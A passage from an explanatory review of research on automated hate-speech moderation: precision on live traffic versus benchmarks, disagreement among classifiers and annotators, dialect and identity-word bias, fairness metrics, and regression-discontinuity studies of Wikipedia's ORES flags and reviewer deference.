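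These estimates cover only wages. They assume that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet and remove it before many more people see it, and they leave out acceptable tweets that reviewers would remove by mistake. The simulation approximates exposure by counting the reactions in a tweet's first ten minutes, which have already happened when the review begins. I trust the comparison between languages more than any of the dollar figures.

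### Why benchmarks look better than live traffic

*HateDay* compares the same models on three kinds of material. Their average precision was 87% on HateCheck (short test cases designed to probe known weaknesses), 40% on existing academic datasets and 9% on the random tweets.

Much of the drop comes from prevalence alone, since the same classifier is less precise where hate is rarer. The targets of hate also differed: politics was a common target in the random tweets but a rare one in the academic collections. Across the twelve languages and countries, models did better where the research collections covered the same targets as real-world hate (a correlation of 0.76), while the number of labelled posts had no significant relation to performance. Twelve cases are too few to establish the cause, but the pattern suggests that labelling posts that match the targets of real-world hate would help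 more than labelling more of the same material.

Benchmarks can also lead a platform to choose the wrong model. On academic datasets in Indonesian, the best open model had an average precision of 90%, compared with 66% for Perspective. On the random tweets, the open model fell to 3.5% and Perspective to 11%.

### Seven systems, the same sentences

A platform's choice of model also determines which posts it flags. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave the same sentences to seven systems: Perspective, the moderation services of OpenAI and the French company Mistral, and four general-purpose language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). They built 958,500 hateful sentences by combining "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups, one of 55 hateful phrases and, in most cases, a call to action. They added several hundred thousand neutral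 and positive sentences to test for false positives.

The mean score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For hateful sentences about "woke people", OpenAI's service averaged 0.42 and Mistral's 0.94. The systems use different thresholds, so these gaps don't directly show how much their decisions differ. OpenAI's service appeared to flag anything above 0.40 and Mistral's anything above about 0.63, so OpenAI's would flag a sentence scored 0.5 and Mistral's would not.

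Some disagreements between systems are too large to be explained by different thresholds. Mistral's service gave positive statements about "alt-right members" an average score of 0.96, while GPT-4o gave them 0.00. When a positive sentence contained a slur against Black people, Claude scored it above 0.85 and OpenAI's service scored it below 0.15. Apparently, Claude treats the slur as decisive and OpenAI's service gives more weight to the friendly sentence around it. Most systems scored positive sentences without slurs below 0.02 on average, but Perspective and Mistral's service averaged about 0.1.

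Sentences assembled from templates are cruder than real abuse, and the test doesn't give a false positive rate for any real site. The results also depend partly on how each model defines hate speech. Fasching and Lelkes gave the language models no definition, to see what each would do by default, but a platform could give the model its own policy.

### Language models with a written policy

Tests from 2026 suggest that a fuller written policy helps small language models a little. *HateDay* found that such models did worse than models trained for the task. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) tested a method that drafts a fuller policy from web research. On a curated test, this raised F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 0.752 to 0.792 for one small model and from 0.810 to 0.831 for another. Most of the gain was in subjective categories such as harassment.

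The results were less encouraging on posts from a real platform. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models on posts from Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, and found that giving them the full platform policy did not close the gap in their performance. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how models handle slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, found that explicit definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. *Case as Judge* (2026) notes that minor changes in a policy's wording can change the decision on the same post, and proposes that models work from past cases instead.

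Language models differ in the kind of error they tend to make. Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, tested Nemotron-3-Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, on 898 conversations between programmers. It wrongly flagged none of the 696 acceptable conversations but caught only 101 of the 202 toxic ones. GPT-5.1 had the opposite problem on Twitter, where it tended to flag acceptable posts. The material may explain part of the difference, since toxicity among programmers is often condescending rather than openly abusive. A platform that receives only a yes or a no from a model has no threshold to adjust if it wants a different balance between missed toxicity and wrongful flags.

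The model's rating of its own confidence was a poor guide to its errors. Rahman and colleagues had a smaller model rate its confidence from 0 to 10, and sending its least confident verdicts to a person caught only 14% of its errors at the best cut-off. Running a second model and reviewing the disagreements caught 5%. They caught far more by having the first model also score eight features of the conversation, such as escalation and subtle criticism, and training a simple classifier to predict from these scores where the model was likely to be wrong. This method sent 9% of the conversations to human reviewers and caught 69% of the errors.

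GPT-5.1 had a definition in its prompt and still couldn't combine high precision with high recall, so adding a policy text has not overturned the result from the tweets. The model is now a year old, though, and it is not known whether the stronger models released since would do better on the same random sample.

### When the annotators disagree

All of these error rates are measured against human labels, which are assumed to be correct. In *HateDay*, all three annotators agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but high agreement is expected when nearly all tweets are plainly harmless. A statistic called kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. In the 2026 audit, kappa was 0.50, which is usually considered moderate.

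Annotators disagreed especially often about the hateful tweets. Of the 423 that Tonneau and colleagues sorted by agreement, all three annotators had marked only 103 as hateful, and 169 had a hateful mark from just one annotator. The first author had reviewed every tweet with at least one such mark. Another panel would probably have labelled many of these tweets differently. A false positive in this kind of test may therefore be a tweet that one careful annotator also marked as hateful and the other two did not.

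Training and expertise affect how consistently people label posts. In *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026), two experts and a trained non-expert labelled 2,030 memes, once for rude tone and once for intolerant content. The experts agreed with each other on about 90% of the memes, with a kappa of 0.77 for tone and 0.78 for content. The non-expert agreed with them on only 67% to 71%, with a kappa between 0.37 and 0.42. The experts had discussed their interpretations and relabelled memes they disagreed on, which may explain some of the gap.

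Some disagreement between annotators arises because a single "hateful" label covers both rudeness and intolerance. In the final labels, 13% of the memes were rude but not intolerant, and 6% were intolerant but civil in tone. Annotators who have only the single label must decide which of the two matters, and a model trained on their labels learns that decision. When Herrmann and colleagues trained a model on the single label, the share of harmful memes it missed exceeded its false positive rate by 74 percentage points. With separate labels, the difference fell to 42 percentage points.

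Disagreement among annotators doesn't explain every classifier error. In the Twitter audit, annotators agreed more about Turkish tweets than about tweets in any other language (a kappa of 0.65), yet Perspective did worst on Turkish, which it doesn't officially support.

### From public models to private platforms

Outsiders can test only the models they have access to. Large platforms also run private models and can use an author's history, the surrounding conversation and reports from other users, which might prevent some of the errors above. Their systems may be better than the public ones, but nobody can establish that from a labelled collection of tweets.

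The 2026 audit came closer than most studies by checking what had happened to each tweet five months later. Of the hateful tweets, 20.4% were gone. Users may have deleted some of these themselves, since Twitter's data did not distinguish user deletions from removals by Twitter, and account suspensions explain only 8.6%. Twitter had suspended 8.4% of the users who posted a hateful tweet and 8.2% of those who didn't. After adjusting for other features of the tweets and the users who posted them, the researchers found that hateful tweets were about as likely to disappear as neutral ones. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear, and adult content was 17 points more likely. Violent hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets, but there were only 60 of them, so the test could have missed a difference of up to about 15 points.

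Twitter changed owners during those five months. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the old moderation team, which stayed for about a month after the tweets appeared. They conclude that the company had put too few resources into moderating hate speech. The removal data fit that explanation, but they would look the same if Twitter's model had missed the tweets or if the company had set a very high threshold.

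The data are even less useful for measuring false positives, because a neutral tweet can disappear for a good reason. Among users whose sampled tweet was neutral, scams made up 23% of the other tweets by those Twitter later suspended, against 0.2% for the rest. Counting mistaken suspensions would require knowing which rule Twitter applied to which post, and the audit has no record of that. It also has no record of whether users appealed or changed how they wrote.

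## Tests across groups: whose speech is wrongly flagged

Researchers test whether a classifier wrongly flags some groups more often than others by comparing either posts that mention different groups, such as gay people or Muslims, or posts written by members of different groups. Comparing authors is harder because platforms rarely record race, so researchers usually compare dialects instead.

### Identity words

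Early toxicity models gave high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the fault to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in 0.5% of all comments. If about a tenth of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, then more than half of those containing "gay" were toxic. A model that treated the word as a sign of abuse would usually be right about those comments, but wrong about people who used the word to describe themselves.

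The harm from this depends on what a site does with the scores. If it deletes high-scoring comments, people who write about being gay lose theirs. Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators instead read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" would appear sooner and everyone else's would be delayed.

### African American English

African American English is a variety of English used by many, but not all, African Americans and by some other people. In 2019 two teams reported that classifiers flagged it far more often than other English.

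Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier on each of two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. One classifier called 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English (wording typical of white Americans' tweets). The other wrongly called 26% of inoffensive tweets in African American English abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in white-aligned English. It also let through 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that crowdworkers had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, but only 4.2% of such tweets in African American English. Perspective had a similar problem, scoring "I saw his ass yesterday" at 0.95 for toxicity and "I saw him yesterday" at 0.06.

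The crowdworkers' labels may have been part of the problem, so Sap and colleagues asked new workers to rate 1,351 tweets under different instructions. Workers given only the text said that tweets in African American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for workers told the dialect and 30.1% for those asked to consider the author's likely race. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have been more lenient to avoid seeming prejudiced.

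Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five datasets and ran them on tweets by two groups of users, one whose wording was typical of Black Americans and one whose wording was typical of white Americans. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifier gave a negative label, such as "hate" or "harassment", significantly more often to tweets from the first group. The largest gap was for the label "offensive" in one dataset, which the classifier gave to 17.3% of the first group's tweets and 6.5% of the second's.

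Some of this gap comes from particular words. The spelling of the n-word that ends in "a", which African Americans often use innocuously, was fifteen times as common in the Black-aligned tweets. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing it, most gaps shrank and some reversed. For example, one classifier labelled 58% of the Black-aligned tweets as hate speech and 65% of the white-aligned ones. Other gaps remained, such as among tweets containing "bitch", where another classifier labelled 7.4% of the Black-aligned tweets as hate speech and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones.

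The agreement between the two teams is weaker evidence than it looks, because both datasets that Sap's team used were among the five that Davidson's team used, and both teams inferred dialect with the same model.

### Other explanations for the dialect gap

The main difficulty is that neither team knew how many tweets in each dialect were really abusive. If one set contains more insults, even an unbiased classifier will flag more of it. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects. Davidson and colleagues said they could not rule out a real difference. They also noted that the dialect model might rely on some of the same words as the abuse labels, and this overlap alone would create a link between dialect and abuse.

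The same assumption can still distort results. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that an open toxicity model gave 10,000 tweets in African American English an average score of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for 10,000 in standard American English. To calculate false positive rates, he assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, though he concedes that some may not have been. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference in scores is error.

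Subject matter is another possible explanation. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) found that some topics were both strongly associated with African American English and often labelled abusive. A classifier might therefore be reacting to what people discuss instead of how they speak. Researchers can control for topic by having someone rewrite each tweet in standard English, but the rewriting can change more than dialect. According to *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), the instructions for one widely used set of original and rewritten tweets led the writers to change vocabulary and formality as well.

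It is also uncertain whether software can identify dialect in short texts. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, calls the task "tricky and contended". Sap and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also testing tweets from people who had stated their race. One of their classifiers called tweets by African Americans offensive 1.5 times as often as tweets by white authors. The ratio was above two when they relied on inferred dialect.

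The gap has persisted under better controls. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024) found bias in most of the scoring tools it tested, even after controlling for grammar, types of vocabulary and meaning in tweets, YouTube material and spoken interviews.

The experiment with instructions is the strongest evidence because the tweets were the same in every condition. Differences in topic, vocabulary or real abuse can't explain why workers judged them less harshly when they were told the dialect. The experiment shows that annotators' labels depend on what they know about the speaker, but it doesn't measure how many extra false positives this causes on a real platform.

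### Blocking a group's speech and missing abuse against it

Two audits published in 2025 tested systems that websites use. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024. They used four collections of text, each half hateful and half harmless. The table gives the error rates for two of them, ToxiGen and HateXplain. ToxiGen is mostly machine-written and contains a lot of hate expressed without slurs. HateXplain consists of short, explicit posts written by people.

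| Service | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hateful missed | HateXplain: harmless flagged | HateXplain: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 52% | 44% | 20% |
| Google | 39% | 36% | 77% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 16% | 64% | 61% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 33% | 41% | 9% |
| Perspective | 1% | 75% | 42% | 21% |

All five services missed more hate when it was implicit and flagged more harmless posts when the language was explicit. Some errors were concentrated on particular groups. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

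To check whether a group's sentences were just harder to classify, Hartmann and colleagues changed only the identity word, replacing the name of a minority with that of the corresponding majority. Most minority terms raised the score, and "gay" raised it by 0.24 on average. The team also hid words one at a time to measure how much each contributed to an error. Words such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" made harmless sentences more likely to be classified as hateful, while "lucky" and "health" made hateful sentences more likely to be missed.

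Two of the researchers then read 928 of the false positives. Many were neutral descriptions of a group. Between 6% and 9%, depending on the service, were counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hate and often repeat its words. They judged 2% to 13% to be hateful, so some of the flags were correct. The providers may have changed their models since 2024.

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited AutoMod, which filters live chat on the streaming site Twitch. They opened channels that only they could see. One automated account sent messages to the chat, a second recorded what appeared, and a third received Twitch's reports on what AutoMod had blocked. Twitch kept banning the accounts, and the team needed 30 developer accounts to finish.

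With every discrimination filter at its maximum, AutoMod blocked 22% of the hateful messages and 16% of the harmless ones. It caught only 6% to 7% of the messages in two collections of implicit hate. When Shukla and colleagues replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur in 110 hateful messages that had passed, AutoMod blocked all of them.

Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words in an empowering or affectionate sense when the intent is clear. Researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had a language model write harmless sentences around them, some educational and some supportive. Twitch's automated filter, AutoMod, blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a medium setting and 98.5% at the maximum. Because the researchers chose the phrases to trigger the filter, these figures don't estimate the false positive rate in ordinary chat, but they do show that a supportive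 context rarely made a difference.

A toxicity filter may block members of a targeted group when they name their group, quote an insult or use reclaimed slurs, words once aimed at them that they now use among themselves. It may also miss attacks on the same people, because someone can write that they are lazy or dangerous without using any of these words.

### What has changed with language models

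Newer language models seem to make fewer mistakes about identity words. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four models in September 2026 on 421 sentence templates, each filled with the names of seven groups. When only the group's name varied, most differences between groups in false positives disappeared. The differences in the full test came largely from reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups.

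The models still differed in which abuse they missed. One missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other six groups, and another missed them 4.4 points more often. In their explanations, the models often described a sentence about women as personal dislike but the same sentence about another group as an attack on a protected group. Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap. The verdicts alone establish the inconsistency, even if a model's explanations don't reveal what caused them.

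Automated systems still have difficulty with reclaimed slurs. *Policy Over Purpose* tested eight systems, four of them built for moderation, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. No system's results reliably matched their judgments, and all eight did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. Some of the models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

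The gaps between languages are larger. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages, both on harmless sentences that resemble hate and on hateful sentences without slurs or profanity. One model, PolyGuard, flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic sentences, its highest rate in any language. It also missed 16% of the hateful Arabic sentences, more than in any other language except Hindi written in Latin script.

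A false positive rate can be misleading by itself. Another of the models, Qwen3Guard-8B, flagged only 20% of harmless sentences in that form of Hindi, its lowest rate anywhere. It looks fairest to Hindi speakers until one sees that it missed 77% of the hate. It flagged few harmless sentences because it flagged few sentences of any kind. (Two of the authors work for a company that builds safety systems, and the developers of both models designed them to screen requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech.)

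Sabadin and colleagues also warn against overinterpreting rankings of groups. Suppose a system has a 10% error rate in each of ten languages and researchers test 100 sentences per language. By chance alone, the highest and lowest measured error rates will differ by about nine percentage points on average.

### Three ways to be equal

To say whether a system treats two groups fairly, we need to decide what should be equal. It could be the flag rate, which is the share of all posts that the system flags, or the false positive rate. It could also be precision, so that a flag is equally reliable whichever group the author belongs to.

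The following example uses invented figures for two groups that write 10,000 posts each. Abuse is twice as common in group A as in group B, and the system catches 80% of the abuse in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts | 1,000 | 500 |
| Acceptable posts | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| Abusive posts flagged | 800 | 400 |
| Acceptable posts flagged | 180 | 190 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 2% |
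| Precision | 82% | 68% |
| Flag rate | 9.8% | 5.9% |

The false positive rates are equal, but a flag on a post from group B is much more likely to be wrong than one on a post from group A. To match A's precision for group B without catching less abuse, the platform would have to cut B's false positives from 190 to 90. B's false positive rate would then be 0.95%, less than half of A's.

A classifier's false positive rate is f = r × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v, where r is recall, p is the prevalence of abuse and v is precision. If the classifier has the same recall and precision for two groups but prevalence differs between them, their false positive rates must also differ, unless the classifier never flags an acceptable post or catches no abuse.

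A platform can still equalise both the false positive rate and precision if it lets recall differ. In the example, it could keep both false positive rates at 2% and lower group A's precision to 68% by catching only 38% of the abuse in group A instead of 80%. Few people would consider this lower recall fair to the targets of the abuse.

Alexandra Chouldechova derived this relation in 2017 while studying scores that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a related result about the scores themselves. If a score is calibrated within each group, the two groups can have the same average score for abusive posts and the same average score for acceptable posts only if prevalence is equal or prediction is perfect.

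Equal flag rates have a different drawback. To flag 9.8% of group B's posts, the platform would need to flag another 390. Only 100 of the group's unflagged posts are abusive, so at least 290 of the new flags would be mistakes.

For penalties on authors, the false positive rate is the most relevant of the three because it measures how likely an acceptable post is to be flagged. Precision matters more to a moderator deciding how far to trust a flag. Neither number is reliable if the labels are biased. Suppose abuse makes up 5% of posts in both groups, but annotators also mark 5% of group A's acceptable posts as abusive because they misread the dialect. Measured prevalence in group A will be 9.75%, and a classifier that reproduces the annotators' mistakes will appear to have no false positives.

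### Remedies

Developers can add harmless training examples containing the words a model wrongly associates with toxicity. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, enough to bring the proportion of toxic comments for each affected word down to the average. This reduced the differences in false positive rates between identity terms by 29%, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help. But most of the original difference remained, and the method works only for words that somebody has listed. Seven years later, commercial services still gave higher toxicity scores to sentences containing "gay".

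Balancing a short list of words can't correct bias against a dialect. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect toxicity while discouraging it from relying on signs of African American English. They report far fewer false positives in that dialect and little loss of accuracy. The method still requires inferring who uses the dialect, and the test labels may contain the bias it is meant to remove.

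Another approach is to correct the labels by telling annotators which dialect they are reading. This made Sap's annotators more lenient, but not necessarily more accurate. An annotator who excuses a real insult as dialect leaves its target unprotected, and that target may well speak the same dialect. Choosing annotators with more expertise doesn't guarantee a solution either. Davidson and colleagues found that a classifier trained on labels from feminist and anti-racist activists labeled Black-aligned tweets sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones.

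A platform could also set a different threshold for each group. The case for this is strongest when scores are miscalibrated. If a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of abuse in one dialect and a 50% chance in another, separate thresholds can correct the double standard that a single threshold creates. If the scores are accurate for both groups, a platform with separate thresholds would delete one person's post and leave up another's that is just as likely to be abusive. Separate thresholds also require the platform to know or guess each author's group. Many users would object to a company inferring their race from their writing, and a harasser could imitate a dialect to get more lenient treatment.

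The most ambitious remedy is a separate model for each community. Davidson and colleagues argue that a single standard is "clearly inappropriate" because communities have different norms, but they found no agreement on how to build anything better. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which introduced the 300 posts used in the test of reclaimed slurs, found that attitudes to such language also vary within the communities that use it. A model trained on a community's majority view would apply that view to members who disagree. It would also need information about who is speaking, since a word that is friendly between two Black users may be an attack when a white user sends it to one of them.

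Human reviewers can sometimes find out who is speaking and to whom, but they have biases too. In surveys, Black and transgender users report that platforms remove their posts about identity unusually often. A toxicity score can draw a reviewer's attention away from superficial signs of who the author is, and on Wikipedia, flags narrowed one gap in how moderators treated different groups of editors.

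## Natural experiments: flags on Wikipedia, hiding and deletion on Facebook

Tests on labelled posts measure how often a model is wrong. They don't show what happens once a platform acts on the scores, such as how often human reviewers accept a mistaken flag, or whether people write less abuse after having a comment removed. Comparing flagged posts with unflagged ones doesn't answer these questions either, because flagged posts are worse on average and reviewers would remove more of them even without seeing the flags.

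Switching the system off for a random half of users would be the most direct test, but it would leave up abuse that the platform could have removed. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the platform's existing threshold.

### Comparing posts on either side of a threshold

If a site hides every comment that scores above 0.90, a comment at 0.899 stays visible and one at 0.901 disappears, although the two are about equally likely to be abusive. Whether the site hides a comment this close to the threshold is therefore almost a matter of chance. If users whose comments scored just above the threshold go on to write less abuse than users whose comments scored just below it, hiding is the likely cause.

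Researchers call this design regression discontinuity. They plot the outcome against the score and fit one line to the comments just below the threshold and another to those just above it. The lines usually slope, because people who write high-scoring comments tend to break the rules more often. The effect is the gap between the lines at the threshold. If the lower line reaches the threshold at 0.20 later abusive comments per author and the upper line starts there at 0.15, hiding prevents 0.05 per author.

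The design fails if something else changes at the same score. If the site also emailed everyone above 0.90, the gap would combine the effects of the hiding and the email. The design also fails if authors can choose their side of the threshold. People who could see their scores might reword a comment until it reached 0.899, and the comments just below the threshold would then come from unusually careful authors. A pile-up of comments just under 0.90 would suggest this. Researchers can also run a placebo test by repeating the analysis on behaviour from before the comment. Hiding can't have affected earlier behaviour, so a jump at the threshold would mean that the two groups already differed.

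A narrower band of scores contains comments that are more alike, but fewer of them, so the estimate is less precise. Whatever the width, the result applies only near the threshold. An effect measured at a threshold of 0.90 may be quite different from the effect of hiding a comment that scores 0.99.

### Flags on Wikipedia

On Wikipedia, a model called ORES flags edits and volunteers decide what to do about them, including whether to undo, or "revert", them. ORES scores each edit from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to damage the article. A tool called RCFilters turns the scores into coloured marks beside the list of recent edits: yellow, which has the lowest threshold, for "maybe damaging", orange for "likely damaging" and red for "very likely damaging". Damage means any harm to an article, including vandalism, so these aren't toxicity scores, but the division of labour is the same as when a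 platform flags abusive posts for review.

In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis reports on work with Benjamin Mako Hill and Aaron Halfaker (2021) that applied regression discontinuity to these flags in 23 language editions. They used non-bot edits from January 2019 to March 2020 with scores within 0.03 of a threshold, and counted an edit as reverted if someone other than its author undid it within 48 hours. The table gives their estimates for the English edition.

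| Flag | Revert rate just below the threshold | Revert rate just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging (yellow) | 5.6% | 17% |
| Likely damaging (orange) | 25% | 47% |
| Very likely damaging (red) | 73% | 80% |

At the yellow threshold, volunteers reverted flagged edits three times as often as unflagged edits of practically the same quality. The design suits Wikipedia well because editors have little control over the scores their edits receive. The red threshold is the least reliable of the three because bots on some editions automatically revert edits above it, so part of the increase in reverts there may not reflect human decisions.

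The team also questions whether it is fair to flag edits at a sharp threshold. Wikipedia's thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and they have changed over time and differed between editions. An edit that scores just above a threshold is much more likely to be reverted than one that scores just below it. Huggle, another tool that volunteers use, avoids this by sorting edits by score, so their attention declines gradually with the risk.

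### How far reviewers follow a flag

Human review protects people from a model's mistakes best when the model's flag doesn't influence the reviewer's verdict. In a hypothetical example, a model wrongly flags 5% of acceptable posts, and a reviewer who sees no flags wrongly condemns 4% of them. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong about 0.2% of acceptable posts. If seeing a flag raises the reviewer's error rate on acceptable posts to 20%, both are wrong about 1%, five times as many.

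The jumps on Wikipedia mean that volunteers' decisions depend on the flag as well as on the edit, so a reviewer who sees the flag is not an independent check on the model. This undermines calculations like Yadav's, which set review thresholds by assuming that reviewers always decide correctly.

However, the jumps reflect more than deference because, as TeBlunthuis notes, a flag makes an edit both more visible and more suspicious. Volunteers may never look closely at many unflagged edits. If a flag only attracted a reader who then judged the edit on its merits, reverts would still rise at the threshold, and the extra reverts would mostly remove real damage. Regression discontinuity can't distinguish this from a reader trusting the flag and barely looking at the edit.

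*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of visibility, because every participant had to look at every suggestion. In this experiment, which used a different task, 2,784 people in the United States checked carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure when they marked one as wrong corrected fewer mistakes than those who only had to mark it. People with favourable attitudes to AI accepted more wrong figures than sceptics did, and attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics. Paying participants for accuracy made no consistent difference.

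Effort may matter in moderation too. On Wikipedia, a volunteer can revert an edit with one click. If a platform lets reviewers confirm a flag with a click but makes them write a reason for dismissing it, they will probably confirm more mistaken flags. The comparison is limited because an emissions figure is either right or wrong, while it is often debatable whether a comment is abusive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

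*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) concluded from a small test on hate speech that hints from a model had a negligible effect on annotators. Annotators who had been labelling posts with the hints labelled 500 new ones without them, and their agreement with one another was nearly the same, with a kappa of 0.57 without hints and 0.59 with them. But kappa measures only how much annotators agree with each other, so they could have accepted some of the model's mistakes and still agreed about as often. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement may overstate quality when all the annotators have seen the same suggestions.

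### Unequal treatment of editors

Volunteers on Wikipedia can see whether an editor has an account and whether they have written a profile, called a user page. Edits made without an account show an IP address instead of a name, and volunteers are suspicious of these edits. The team tested whether flags reduce or reinforce this suspicion.

| Author of the edit | Flag | Revert rate just below | Revert rate just above |
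|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered | Yellow | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Registered | Yellow | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Unregistered | Orange | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Registered | Orange | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Registered, no user page | Yellow | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Registered, with user page | Yellow | 4.0% | 7.4% |

The gap between unregistered and registered editors fell from 8.9 to 4.9 percentage points at the yellow threshold, and from 18 to 5.7 points at the orange one. TeBlunthuis suggests that volunteers already watch unregistered editors closely, so flags mainly help them find damage by registered editors that they would otherwise miss. ORES overestimated how likely unregistered editors were to cause damage, so a biased model can apparently make outcomes more equal if its users are more biased than it is.

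This is a limited kind of fairness. Unregistered editors were no better off, because volunteers reverted more edits from both groups, and the gap narrowed because the increase was larger for registered editors. ORES also overestimates the damage that unregistered editors do, so an equal revert rate at the same score does not mean equal treatment for the same conduct.

Among registered editors, the yellow flag widened the gap between those with and without a user page from 1.6 to 10.7 points. The team detected no such difference at the other thresholds. One explanation they offer is that volunteers weren't especially suspicious of editors without user pages, so the flag had little human bias to correct, while the model's bias against these editors remained.

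To judge whether flags lead to more mistakes, the team counted disputed reverts, which are reverts later undone by someone other than the edit's author or the person who reverted it. For unregistered editors, the disputed share of reverts fell slightly, from 3.1% to 2.8% at the orange threshold and from 3.3% to 2.9% at the red one. It did not clearly change at the yellow threshold, or at any threshold for editors without user pages.

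Disputed reverts are an imperfect measure of error. Many wrongful reverts probably go undisputed, because a third person has to notice the edit and care enough to restore it, and that person can also be wrong. A third editor who has seen the flag may hesitate to restore the edit, in which case deference would make disputes rarer without making reverts more accurate. Edits on the two sides of a threshold are alike, but the reverted ones may differ, because the flag changes which edits volunteers revert.

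The number of disputed reverts can also rise while the disputed share falls. Near the orange threshold, volunteers reverted about 335 of every thousand unflagged edits by unregistered editors and 502 of every thousand flagged ones. At the estimated rates, about 10 of the 335 would be disputed and about 14 of the 502. Judged by disputes, each revert was slightly more likely to be right with a flag, so precision rose, but unregistered editors were also more likely to be wrongly reverted, so the false positive rate rose too.

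### Differences between language editions

Wang and Zhu (2022), in *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?*, applied the same design to four million edits from 17 language editions. They classified editions with fewer than 100,000 edits a month as small and those with more than 500,000 as large.

Volunteers responded to different flags depending on the size of the edition. In small editions, the lowest flag raised the revert rate by about 2.4 percentage points, while the highest had no detectable effect. In large editions, the lowest flag made almost no difference and the highest raised the revert rate by about 3.6 points. Wang and Zhu infer that volunteers in large editions use the tool to remove the worst vandalism quickly, while those in small editions use it to look for anything that might be harmful.

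Worryingly, the model seems to have worked worst in the small editions, where the lowest flag influenced volunteers most. Among these editions' edits below the lowest threshold, those with higher scores were reverted less often, the opposite of what a useful model should produce.

Flags mattered less on articles that more people were editing. The lowest flag raised the revert rate by about half a percentage point on the least active third of articles and had no detectable effect on the rest. Editors who follow an article closely probably read its new edits whether or not they are flagged, so they would be a more independent check than someone working through a list of flags.

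At the lowest threshold, flags narrowed the gap between unregistered and registered editors in small editions, widened it in medium-sized ones and made no detectable difference in large ones. Wang and Zhu suggest that ORES may treat the two groups differently in different editions, because each edition has its own training data and language features.

These effects are much smaller than those TeBlunthuis's team found. Across all 17 editions, even the highest flag raised the revert rate by only about 3 points, compared with 7 or 8 in the earlier estimates for English. For the lowest flag, the earlier estimate was a jump of more than 11 points, but the newer one is close to zero in large editions. Both studies used edits from roughly the same period and the same band of scores, and neither explains the discrepancy. The lowest flag is hidden unless a volunteer turns it on, which makes a weak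 effect in large editions more plausible. The evidence that flags influence reviewers is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular effect size.

### When crossing the threshold only raises the chance of action

A flag on Wikipedia appears whenever a score exceeds the threshold. On Facebook, crossing the threshold makes deletion more likely but not certain. Facebook may delete a comment below the threshold because users report it, and other systems may prevent the deletion of a comment above it. Researchers call this kind of regression discontinuity fuzzy.

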